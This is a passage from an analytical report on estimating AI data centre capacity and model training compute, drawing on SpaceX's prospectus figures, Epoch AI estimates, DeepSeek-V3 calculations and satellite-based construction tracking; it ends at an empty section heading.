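The delay between sale and use is another source of error. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The servers then have to reach the data centre, where Epoch AI says installation can take "weeks or months". Epoch AI's data centre estimates use a one-quarter lag as a rough average for the whole delay.

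The lag between sale and use matters because sales have grown so fast. Nvidia's revenue from computing equipment came to about $264 billion between February 2022 and October 2025, and the last three quarters averaged $37 billion each. If chips take one quarter to go into service, about 14 percent of that equipment, by value, was not yet running at the end of the period. If they take two quarters, the share is about 28 percent. The share of computing capacity not yet running would be higher, because newer chips perform more operations per dollar.

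### What SpaceX told investors

Most AI developers publish little about individual data centres, but SpaceX had to disclose more when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It sent a confidential draft of its prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 30 March 2026, published the prospectus on 20 May and amended it on 1 June. The table compares the draft, *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the amended version, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

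| Subject | Draft, 30 March | Amendment, 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| "Compute power" of both Colossus sites | 0.7 GW | About 1.0 GW |
| Time to bring the first cluster online | 122 days at Colossus, 91 at Colossus II | The same |
| Industry benchmark for a new 100 MW site | About two years, with 91 days described as eight times faster | About two years |
| Construction cost at Colossus II | $2.7 million per MW, against a benchmark of $12.3 million | "Considerably lower" than benchmarks |
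| "Gigawatt-scale" | Not in the glossary | Designed to generate, transmit or consume about a gigawatt or more |

The first row can be compared with Musk's post of 17 January, which announced a gigawatt at Colossus 2. Ten weeks later, his company SpaceX gave 0.7 gigawatts for both sites together. In the same draft, SpaceX claimed to be the first company to deploy a "gigawatt-scale" training cluster. It later added a definition that makes this claim easier to defend, because a cluster can qualify by its design or by the capacity of its power plant, even if its chips draw much less.

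Both totals agree fairly well with Epoch AI's estimates if "compute power" means the AI servers alone. SpaceX says it has additional power for running the data centres, which supports this reading. Removing the 14 percent that Epoch AI allows for other computing equipment leaves about 300 MW of AI servers at Colossus 1. The same calculation for Colossus 2 gives 430 MW in early April and 830 MW in mid-June. Together, the two sites would have had about 730 MW in April and 1,130 MW in June, and SpaceX's figure for 1 June falls between these totals. But the agreement is only weak support, because Epoch AI took its June figure for Colossus 2 from SpaceX's filing.

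SpaceX's chip counts for Colossus II, which total at least 440,000, include a phase that was still under construction when the company filed.

The 122 and 91 days apply only to the first cluster at each site, so an observer who applied the 91 days to all of Colossus II would predict a completion date that is far too early. SpaceX also does not say in its summary when the count began. The comparison with a two-year benchmark favours SpaceX, because the benchmark is for a site built on empty land and Colossus reused a factory shell.

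### What a false figure could cost

Investors can sue more easily over a false figure in a prospectus than over one in a post on X. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets them sue if a registration statement was materially false or misleading when it took effect, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so several groups of lawyers have a reason to check the numbers. To sue over a social media post, investors would normally have to use Rule 10b-5, the general rule against securities fraud, which requires them to show that they relied on the statement and that its author knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

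This threat has limits. The SEC does not vouch for a prospectus's accuracy, as the standard warning on SpaceX's cover page states. SpaceX also presents some of its largest claims as opinions, such as that it operates what it "believe[s]" to be the largest AI training clusters on Earth. Such a claim is harder to challenge in court than a number of megawatts. US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), in *Letter to SEC re SpaceX IPO*, urged the SEC to delay the share sale and warned that investors could have "little recourse for any corporate misconduct".

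Section 11 liability applies to the registration statement that takes effect, not to earlier drafts, so it never applied to the figure of $2.7 million per megawatt, which SpaceX removed before publication. The deletion alone does not show that the figure was false. SEC staff often ask companies to clarify or support claims in a draft, and the SEC has since released its correspondence with SpaceX, according to Usvyatsky and McKenna, who write the newsletter Deep Quarry.

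### The deleted $2.7 million

In the draft, SpaceX described the $2.7 million per megawatt as the "data center construction costs" of the first two clusters at the site it later renamed Colossus II. Morningstar treated that figure as the cost of SpaceX's AI infrastructure and concluded that rent from Anthropic would repay the investment in under a month. If that were right, AI data centres would be extraordinarily profitable and investors would rush to build more.

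The figure of $2.7 million per megawatt cannot include the chips. The first cluster has 110,000 chips on 210 MW, or about 524 chips per megawatt of AI servers, so the figure comes to about $5,200 per chip. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the same kind of chip, costs Nvidia about $6,400 to make. At the prices Nvidia's customers pay, the chips alone would cost $17 million to $22 million per megawatt.

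Epoch AI's cost model supports the same conclusion. It estimates that a data centre costs $38 million per megawatt of IT power, including $12 million for construction. SpaceX's benchmark of $12.3 million is almost identical to the construction figure, so both figures probably cover buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. The other $26 million goes mainly to chips, servers and networking.

The next table uses Epoch AI's estimate of 490 MW of IT power at Colossus 2 in early April to test the claim of a quick payback. It assumes that Anthropic's full rent of $1.25 billion a month goes towards recovering the investment.

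| Costs included | Cost per MW | Total for 490 MW | Months of rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's construction cost only | $2.7 million | $1.3 billion | 1.1 |
| SpaceX's construction cost plus Epoch AI's cost for the computing equipment | $28.7 million | $14.1 billion | 11 |
| Epoch AI's full cost | $38 million | $18.6 billion | 15 |

The first row roughly reproduces Morningstar's result. Morningstar's figure of 2.2 months at twice the cost implies payback in 1.1 months at the original cost, rather than "under a month". With the computing equipment included, payback takes about a year, not counting electricity, staff or interest.

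Anthropic may rent more or less than 490 MW. But Colossus 1 alone has 340 MW, and at the cost in the second row, Anthropic's rent would take almost eight months to cover even that much capacity. SpaceX's actual spending also rules out a payback within weeks. According to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*, the company spent $7.72 billion on AI infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026 alone, which equals about six months of Anthropic's rent.

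SpaceX may still have built Colossus II cheaply, but saving $9 million per megawatt on construction would reduce the full cost by only about a quarter, because most of the money goes to the chips.

### Owners and tenants

The Anthropic lease shows that a company can use a large amount of computing capacity it doesn't own. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that Anthropic first rented Colossus 1 and then expanded to Colossus 2, as its co-founder Tom Brown announced on X. The monthly fee runs until May 2029 and was lower in May and June 2026, while the capacity ramped up. Payments from July 2026 onward would total almost $44 billion.

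However, under the terms Willison quoted from the prospectus, either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic is therefore committed to only about $3.75 billion at any given time, and SpaceX could take the chips back within three months if it needed them for a large training run of its own. An estimate of either company's computing capacity for 2028 should not treat the lease as fixed.

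SpaceX has since found a second large tenant, Google. In *SpaceX*, the newsletter Robonomics quotes the terms of their agreement, dated 5 June 2026. Google pays $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, along with processors and memory. After December 2026, either side can end this agreement, too, with 90 days' notice.

The Google contract includes a chip count, so its price per chip can be used to estimate how much capacity Anthropic rents. If Google's chips are GB200s, Google pays about $3,300 a month per H100-equivalent. At that price, Anthropic's fee would rent about 378,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 accounts for 276,000 of them, leaving 102,000, or about 40,000 GB200s, at Colossus 2. Robonomics estimates about 95,000 chips for Anthropic. Neither estimate is very reliable, because customers negotiate different prices and the chips at Colossus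 1 are older.

The leases take a large share of SpaceX's capacity, even before counting Anthropic's part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 1 and 2 total about 1.39 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting Colossus 1 and 110,000 GB200s for Google leaves about 830,000, or 60 percent. Anthropic's chips at Colossus 2 and the chips Cursor uses reduce this further. If Google's chips are at a newer SpaceX site, more of Colossus 2 is left for Grok. Either way, counting all of SpaceX's capacity as available for Grok would substantially overstate what Grok can use.

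Ownership figures understate the computing capacity available to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company owns at most a small share of the chips it uses, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the company that rents them out. Before it became part of SpaceX, xAI was the only large independent AI developer that owned most of the chips it used. Its ownership figure was a reasonable guide to the capacity it had for training until it began renting some to a competitor. Epoch AI now publishes separate estimates of the chips that developers use.

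### Gigawatts at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers that rent their chips often state their capacity in gigawatts, whether it is running, under contract or only planned. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's available compute had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the company's commitments at about 30 gigawatts, with a total cost of about $1.4 trillion over many years.

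Friar's figure is the better guide to what OpenAI could use at the time, but she did not specify whether it covered whole data centres or only the computers. If it covered whole data centres, the computers' share would have been about 1.4 to 1.6 gigawatts. Altman's figure was about 16 times as large and mostly covered data centres that had not yet been built. Some of OpenAI's agreements at the time were not binding, such as a letter of intent with Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts.

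Adding up separate announcements can also count the same capacity twice. In 2025, OpenAI announced 4.5 gigawatts of data centres with Oracle and 6 gigawatts of chips from AMD. Some of the AMD chips could be installed in data centres that OpenAI has already announced with another partner.

Anthropic has mostly announced contracts. In October 2025, it agreed with Google to use up to a million TPUs and expected "well over a gigawatt" to come online in 2026. A month later, it committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, with the option of contracting up to a gigawatt more. The Google gigawatt figure is capacity planned for a specific year, while the Microsoft one is a maximum that Anthropic may never reach.

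Outside estimates can give a minimum for Anthropic's operating capacity. If Anthropic uses all of Amazon's New Carlisle site, that site and Colossus 1 would give it about 1.4 gigawatts of IT power. This total leaves out Anthropic's share of Colossus 2, Google's TPUs and any other sites, so it is probably well below what Anthropic uses.

### Capital spending and dates

Companies report capital spending, the money they put into buildings and equipment, every quarter. It doesn't reliably predict when new capacity will open, because the same amount can pay for very different things. SpaceX's $7.72 billion would cover about 200 MW of complete data centre at Epoch AI's full-cost figure. If it all went on construction at $2.7 million per megawatt, it would cover almost 2,900 MW of buildings without chips, and filling them would take tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips.

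The timing of payments also doesn't closely match the timing of openings. Colossus 2 gained about 456 MW of IT power between early April and mid-June 2026. At $28.7 million per megawatt, that capacity cost about $13 billion, far more than SpaceX spent on AI infrastructure in the first quarter. Some of the money could have been paid in 2025 and some after the chips were running, depending on when payments to suppliers were due. Other spending takes years to add computing capacity. According to The Decoder, SpaceX plans to buy $2.8 billion of gas turbines over three years, and these will add no computing capacity until there are computers for them to power.

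A fall in spending is just as hard to interpret. A company may have postponed a data centre, or it may have paid less for its chips or leased a building instead of buying one. Much of the spending on computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic appears in their cloud providers' accounts, mixed with spending for other customers. An observer needs evidence from the site or from a contract that names it to establish when a particular data centre opens.

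## From computing capacity to the compute of one training run

Knowing exactly how many chips a data centre has is not enough to work out how much compute went into any one model. Observers estimate training compute from the chips used and how long they ran (the hardware method), from the model's size and the amount of data it was trained on (the token method), or from the finished model's test scores (the benchmark method).

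### Chips and time

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies this method to ImageGPT, an early image model from OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to running 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips for one day. It did not disclose the number format, so Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit format, in which a V100 peaks at 1.25×10¹⁴ operations per second. Epoch AI also assumed 30 percent utilisation. The resulting estimate of 8.1×10²¹ FLOP depends on these two assumptions, even though OpenAI disclosed more than most developers do now.

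Utilisation is well below 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's usual range for large runs is 30 to 50 percent, but there isn't much evidence behind it. Only 22 of the models in Epoch AI's study of why training compute had grown had a utilisation estimate. Some recent runs fall outside the range. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for pretraining on Nvidia's B300 chips, which Colossus 2 also contains, or 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. *Thomson* (2026) gives one model's training compute as 4.6×10²³ FLOP, on chips that could have performed 7.1×10²³ at their peak, a utilisation of about 65 percent. The two reports may not count the same operations.

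Time can mean the hours the chips spent on useful work or the days between the start and end of the run, and utilisation depends on which is used. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open model trained at a Swiss supercomputing centre, gives an estimated 6.74×10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million chip-hours for training, not counting failures and downtime. At the usual peak speed for that generation of chip, this is a utilisation of about 32 percent. The report also estimates that a realistic schedule, with overheads, would be 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. Utilisation over that whole schedule would be about 21 percent. An outsider usually knows the calendar dates, if anything, and so needs the lower figure.

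Sometimes the only public evidence is the cost of the training run. Dividing that cost by the rental price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, and the rest of the calculation is the same. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 1.1×10²⁵ to 1.0×10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range.

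### Parameters and tokens

The token method needs no information about chips:

Training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of words it reads. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. If the developer goes through the same data twice, the tokens count twice.

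Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the inputs, because it doesn't require guessing utilisation. The 6 is an approximation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, uses values between 5 and 8 depending on the model's design, with 6 as the default for the design most chatbots use.

Using the wrong parameter count is a bigger mistake. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Putting the total into the formula would overestimate its training compute by a factor of 18.

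Published estimates may also cover different stages of training. *Limite 1B* (2026) charts the training compute of several small models, calculated with this formula. The figure for its own model includes pretraining and fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. For one rival, the chart counts only a single later stage, and for another it assumes that the developer used as many tokens as for the previous version. The chart's notes disclose these differences, but anyone who compares the numbers without reading the notes will miss them.

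For most closed models, the main obstacle is that the developer publishes neither number.

### Test scores

When neither chips nor tokens are known, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the unknown model's score and takes the median across tests.

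Epoch AI checked the method by leaving out models with known training compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5. For the largest Llama 3 model, the method gave 2.6×10²⁵ FLOP against a true value of 3.8×10²⁵. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 times the true value.

The method overestimates the compute used to train newer models, because better training techniques let developers reach the same score with less. *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis newsletter (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a curve fitted to last year's models would overestimate a new model's compute by a factor of four. Epoch AI therefore fitted its curves only to relatively efficient models, and did not apply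 them to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others. The method also can't be used to study how compute affects test scores, because it already assumes a relationship between them.

### Epoch AI's confidence grades

Epoch AI gives each model in its database one of three grades and defines each grade as a 90 percent interval. The last column shows each grade's interval for an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP.

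| Grade | Typical evidence | Within a factor of | Interval for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Everything reported, or only utilisation assumed | 3 | 3×10²⁵ to 3×10²⁶ |
| Likely | Several details ambiguous | 10 | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ |
| Speculative | Plausible ranges for unreported chips and training time | about 31 | 3×10²⁴ to 3×10²⁷ |

The grade applies to whichever of compute, parameters and amount of data is least certain, so the compute estimate can be more certain than the grade suggests. Epoch AI has not always graded consistently. It uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate here, but in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, from around mid-2025, it grades the estimate for the same model "low-precision", a grade above speculative.

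### Two methods applied to DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 to apply both the token method and the hardware method. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million hours on H800 chips, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The token method gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP

An H800 peaks at about 9.9×10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit format, so the chips could have performed about 9.5×10²⁴ operations over those hours. Dividing the token method's estimate by this maximum gives a utilisation of 35 percent, which is within the usual range. An observer who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 30 to 50 percent utilisation would have calculated 2.8×10²⁴ to 4.7×10²⁴ FLOP, which includes the token method's estimate.

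DeepSeek's own engineers reported higher utilisation. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion from the simple formula. Much of the difference probably arises because the formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. The paper also gives a utilisation figure that counts attention between every pair of tokens, including later ones that the model ignores.

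| What the count includes | FLOP per token | Pretraining compute | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters | 222 billion | 3.3×10²⁴ | 35% |
| Attention to earlier tokens as well | 250 billion | 3.7×10²⁴ | 39% |
| Attention between all tokens | 280 billion (implied) | 4.2×10²⁴ | 44% |

All three rows describe the same chips doing the same work, so one developer's utilisation figure can be a quarter higher than another's with no real difference in speed.

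The published hours are also consistent with the training speed. Zhao and colleagues report that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the published total of 2.664 million. DeepSeek also gives a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which multiplied by 14.8 gives exactly the published total. The match may be this close because DeepSeek calculated the total from the training speed instead of adding up logged hours, in which case the total leaves out any time lost to interruptions.

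### What the $5.6 million paid for

The widely quoted $5.576 million cost of DeepSeek-V3 comes from the same chip-hours. DeepSeek added 119,000 hours for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, for a total of 2.788 million, then multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The cost table also has no entry for training the R1 series of reasoning models, which DeepSeek used to improve V3 in post-training.

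Many readers in January 2025 nevertheless took the figure as the cost of developing a leading model. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis compared this to mistaking one item on a bill of materials for the price of the whole product. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it had split off from. They put the total cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion. If their chip estimate is roughly right, the training run used about 4 percent of the chips (2,048), and all 50,000 could have supplied the 2.788 million chip-hours in 56 hours.

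The $5.6 million figure is a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating the final run on rented chips, with all the design decisions already made. It is little help in estimating how many chips DeepSeek has or how large its next run could be.

### How large a run could Colossus 2 support?

For most closed models, outsiders have to work in the opposite direction, from a site's capacity to a possible training run. Suppose Epoch AI is exactly right that Colossus 2 has 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, with a combined peak of 2.2×10²¹ 8-bit operations per second. Suppose also that a developer gives one run 25 to 100 percent of the chips, achieves 30 to 50 percent utilisation and trains for 60 to 180 days.

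| Share of chips | Utilisation | Duration | FLOP at 8-bit peak | FLOP at 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 60 days | 8.6×10²⁶ | 4.3×10²⁶ |
| 50% | 40% | 120 days | 4.6×10²⁷ | 2.3×10²⁷ |
| 100% | 50% | 180 days | 1.7×10²⁸ | 8.6×10²⁷ |

In the 8-bit column, the highest figure is 20 times the lowest. The share of chips contributes a factor of 4, duration a factor of 3 and utilisation a factor of about 1.7. Better satellite images would not narrow this range, because the example treats the number of chips as known.

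Number format adds another factor of two to the uncertainty. Chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but the shorter numbers are less precise, and developers often use both in the same run. If the format is unknown, the compute estimate ranges from 4.3×10²⁶ to 1.7×10²⁸ FLOP, a factor of 40. If utilisation could also be as low as Beam's 18 percent, the factor is about 67.

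DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for DeepSeek-V3's training run in 8-bit format, but the run achieved only about 17 percent of the chips' 8-bit peak. Combining that peak with the usual 30 to 50 percent utilization would have overestimated the training compute by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9. The figures in the 8-bit column for Colossus 2 may be too high for the same reason. The token method avoids this problem because the number of operations is the same in either format. Epoch AI counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, even though a 16-bit operation may be worth more.

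The top of the range can't describe a finished run, because Epoch AI dates the site's current capacity to 15 June 2026, and 180 days of training on it would end on 12 December. SpaceX has rented part of the site to Anthropic since June. If Google's 110,000 chips are also at the site, at most 75 percent of its capacity is left for everyone else, and the upper limit at the 8-bit peak falls to about 1.3×10²⁸ FLOP.

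### What the other chips are doing

Outsiders have a better breakdown of compute for OpenAI than for any other large developer. Epoch AI combined press reports of OpenAI's 2024 spending with its own estimates of the cost of training the released models.

| Use of compute, 2024 | Approximate spending |
|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion |
| Experiments, other research and unreleased models | $4.5 billion |
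| Serving users | $1.8 billion |

Final runs therefore took about 7 percent of the total. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. They probably also leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. For research and development alone, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share of final runs at 9.6 percent for OpenAI, 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax. They caution that these are shares of spending. The final runs' share of operations would be higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

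A training run that accounts for a small share of a company's spending in a year can still occupy a large share of its chips while it lasts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably starting in May 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total capacity at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If capacity grew at a steady percentage rate, it was about 200,000 in the middle of 2024, and GPT-4.5 occupied between 20 and 50 percent of it.

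According to the same Epoch AI page, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development. In 2024, about three quarters went to research and development. Epoch AI does not say how much of the 2025 research share went to final runs. If it was still about 10 percent, final runs would take around 5 percent of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so final runs would use about 84,000 of them averaged over a year, or about 335,000 if OpenAI did all its final training in three months.

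Developers can also train several models at once, for example by pretraining the next one while reinforcement learning continues on the previous one. The share of a site used for a particular run can then change from week to week. If a developer links two data centres for pretraining, or generates practice answers for reinforcement learning in a third, the run can also be larger than the largest building could support alone.

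### Reinforcement learning

All three methods are less reliable for reinforcement learning, because much of the time goes to generating attempted answers and only some of the work is updating the model's weights.

The difficulty with the hardware method is estimating utilisation. In reinforcement learning, generating answers one token at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, and the chips that update the model may have to wait for finished attempts. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining on H800s. For reinforcement learning, they give 5 to 20 percent in the main text but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. At 5 percent utilisation, the same chips perform one eighth as many operations in a month as at 40 percent, so a month of activity at a site is weak evidence of the compute used unless the stage of training is also known.

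The token method's factor of 6 no longer applies, because the model writes many tokens that it never learns from. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes six more. If a developer keeps one attempt in four, each token the model learns from takes 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 operations per parameter, more than twice the formula's 6. This excludes any second model that grades the attempts. Developers seldom publish how many tokens a model wrote or how many they discarded.

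The benchmark method fails for reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. They score much better for the same training compute and use more compute when they answer, so Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to them. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a rough calculation of how large the error could be. With the new techniques, a developer could spend about $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training and match an older model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. A curve fitted to older models would overestimate the newer model's compute by a factor of about nine.

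Post-training took only 0.2 percent of DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours, but the share has probably grown a great deal since then. According to one estimate cited by Epoch AI, the compute for this kind of post-training grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1 percent of pretraining compute to 100 percent in eight months. Epoch AI expected the growth to slow within about a year. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training took between 1 and 30 percent of the compute used to train the underlying model. The range is wide because OpenAI had disclosed so little.

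It is also unclear which compute should count toward a training run. A developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one. Two observers with the same information could publish very different figures depending on how they answer.

### Estimates for particular models

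Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI labels the best estimates in this list "high-precision", which appears to correspond to the Confident grade.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10²⁵ | Reported hardware and duration, low-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4×10²⁵ | Low-precision, and probably too low |
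| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5×10²⁶ | Comparison with other models, speculative |
| Grok 3 | 4.6×10²⁶ | Hardware, training time and statements by xAI and Musk, high-precision |
| Grok 4 | about 5×10²⁶ | Largest known run, from a separate Epoch AI summary |
| GPT-5 | No figure | Probably less than GPT-4.5 |

The compute estimate for Grok 3 is better than most because xAI and Musk talked about its hardware. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 differ by less than 10 percent, which is far too small a difference to establish which model used more compute.

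Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 are hard to reconcile. Its estimate of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at 30 to 50 percent utilisation and 16-bit speed, implies between 9×10²⁵ and 7×10²⁶ FLOP. Even the low end is over 40 percent above the 6.4×10²⁵ on the list. The hardware estimate is probably closer to the truth, because Epoch AI says it has more evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about total operations. Epoch AI also expects, in a separate estimate, that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than Grok 4's roughly $500 million.

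Until GPT-5, OpenAI used roughly 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT than for the one before. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had very likely used less than GPT-4.5. Its explanation is that from about September 2024, additional post-training could improve models with far less compute than additional pretraining. Applying the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more training data, and OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release a model soon, so it trained a smaller model and did as much post-training on it as it could.

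This account fits what outsiders know, but OpenAI has not published the figures that would confirm it. The account also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

A shortage of chips may also have held OpenAI back, as Transformer argues. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP at 16-bit speed and 40 percent utilisation would occupy about 293,000 H100s for 100 days. That was about three quarters of OpenAI's total computing capacity at the end of 2024, including the chips that served its users.

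Outsiders have much less evidence about closed models released in 2026. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then a year old, as the largest known training run, though a developer may have trained a larger model. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest run had kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, it would have reached about 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Colossus 2 could support a run of that size in about four months with half its chips, at 16-bit speed and slightly over 40 percent utilisation. Outsiders would need a developer to publish a model's token count or chip-hours to find out whether anyone has trained one that large.

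## Announced data centre opening dates against construction on the ground

Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, became "fully operational" in October 2025, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025). Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts seven buildings in operation at that time, out of about 30 planned. The DataCenterNews article says construction began in September 2024 and the seven buildings were running seven months later. Epoch AI counts from February 2024, when images first showed land clearing, and did not consider the seven buildings operational until June 2025, 16 months later.

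### From cleared land to usable capacity

The credit-rating company Moody's describes five stages after a data centre is financed. Builders complete the structure, the site gets electricity from the grid or its own generators, engineers test the equipment, the tenant installs its computers and starts using them, and the site eventually reaches the steady use set out in its contract. A project can stall between any two of these stages, and images show the early stages much better than the later ones.

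| Stage | What an image can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Land cleared | Bare, levelled ground | Whether the developer has permits, customers and equipment |
| Shell and roof | Steel frame, walls, finished roof | The state of the interior |
| Cooling and backup generators | Units on or beside the building | Whether they are connected |
| Power supply | Substation or turbines | Whether electricity is flowing |
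| Testing | Leftover equipment, sometimes turning fans | Whether the systems work under load |
| Chips installed | Nothing directly | Number and type of chips |

Epoch AI assumes that a data centre building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, it waits for evidence of both. The actual wait can be longer. At New Carlisle, Epoch AI counted Building 16 as operational about six months after an image showed its finished roof, and Building 11 after seven and a half months. It allowed nine months for Buildings 17 and 18 because their generators and cooling were unfinished in June 2026. However, these intervals are a poor test of the 150-day rule because Epoch AI inferred several of the opening dates from the age of the roofs, since the buildings have no external cooling equipment to observe.

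*Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by the satellite analysis company SynMax, examines 138 American projects scheduled to open in 2025 and finds that the median build time was five months shorter than SynMax's older baseline. Meta completed the fastest project by putting chips in large tents while the permanent buildings were unfinished, but its 11 projects took longer on average than the industry as a whole. SynMax's medians exclude the tents and extreme delays, so they describe ordinary projects. They also cover only projects that have broken ground, so they don't show how many announced projects never start construction.

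### Why a finished building may have no power

Connecting a new site to the grid takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis newsletter. Builders can finish a data centre's shell in well under a year. Many developers therefore generate their own electricity, but turbines have long waiting lists and need permits, and gas turbines also need a pipeline.

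Abilene shows how easily an observer can mistake a finished building for a working one. The site belongs to Stargate, a joint project of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four of the eight buildings were operating, with 0.6 gigawatts of facility power. Within a week, after Oracle's post about 200 megawatts, Epoch AI halved the power estimate to 0.3 gigawatts and moved the expected opening of the last two buildings from July to November. Later, when Epoch AI counted four buildings as operating, its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2025) described the other four as roofed, with work continuing inside, and the substation as apparently complete.

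STACK Infrastructure, the developer of the Stargate site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, wanted to build two gas-fired power plants there. Each was planned to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a stricter permit, but the state's environmental regulator calculated that they could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. On 23 March 2026 the regulator postponed its review to July and ordered a public hearing. Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April and applied to use fuel cells, which emit far less.

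Fuel cells also need gas, and the pipeline had lost its planned route across state land. In May the federal energy regulator opened a full review, which made the contractual completion date of 15 August unachievable. Knuhtsen and colleagues then moved their forecast for first power to 2029. Oracle told investors on 10 June that it expected to deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. The 2029 date is only a forecast, but the regulators' documents give specific reasons to doubt Oracle's date. Satellite images showed foundation work at the site but could not have revealed the pipeline problem.

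### What the surveys of delay measured

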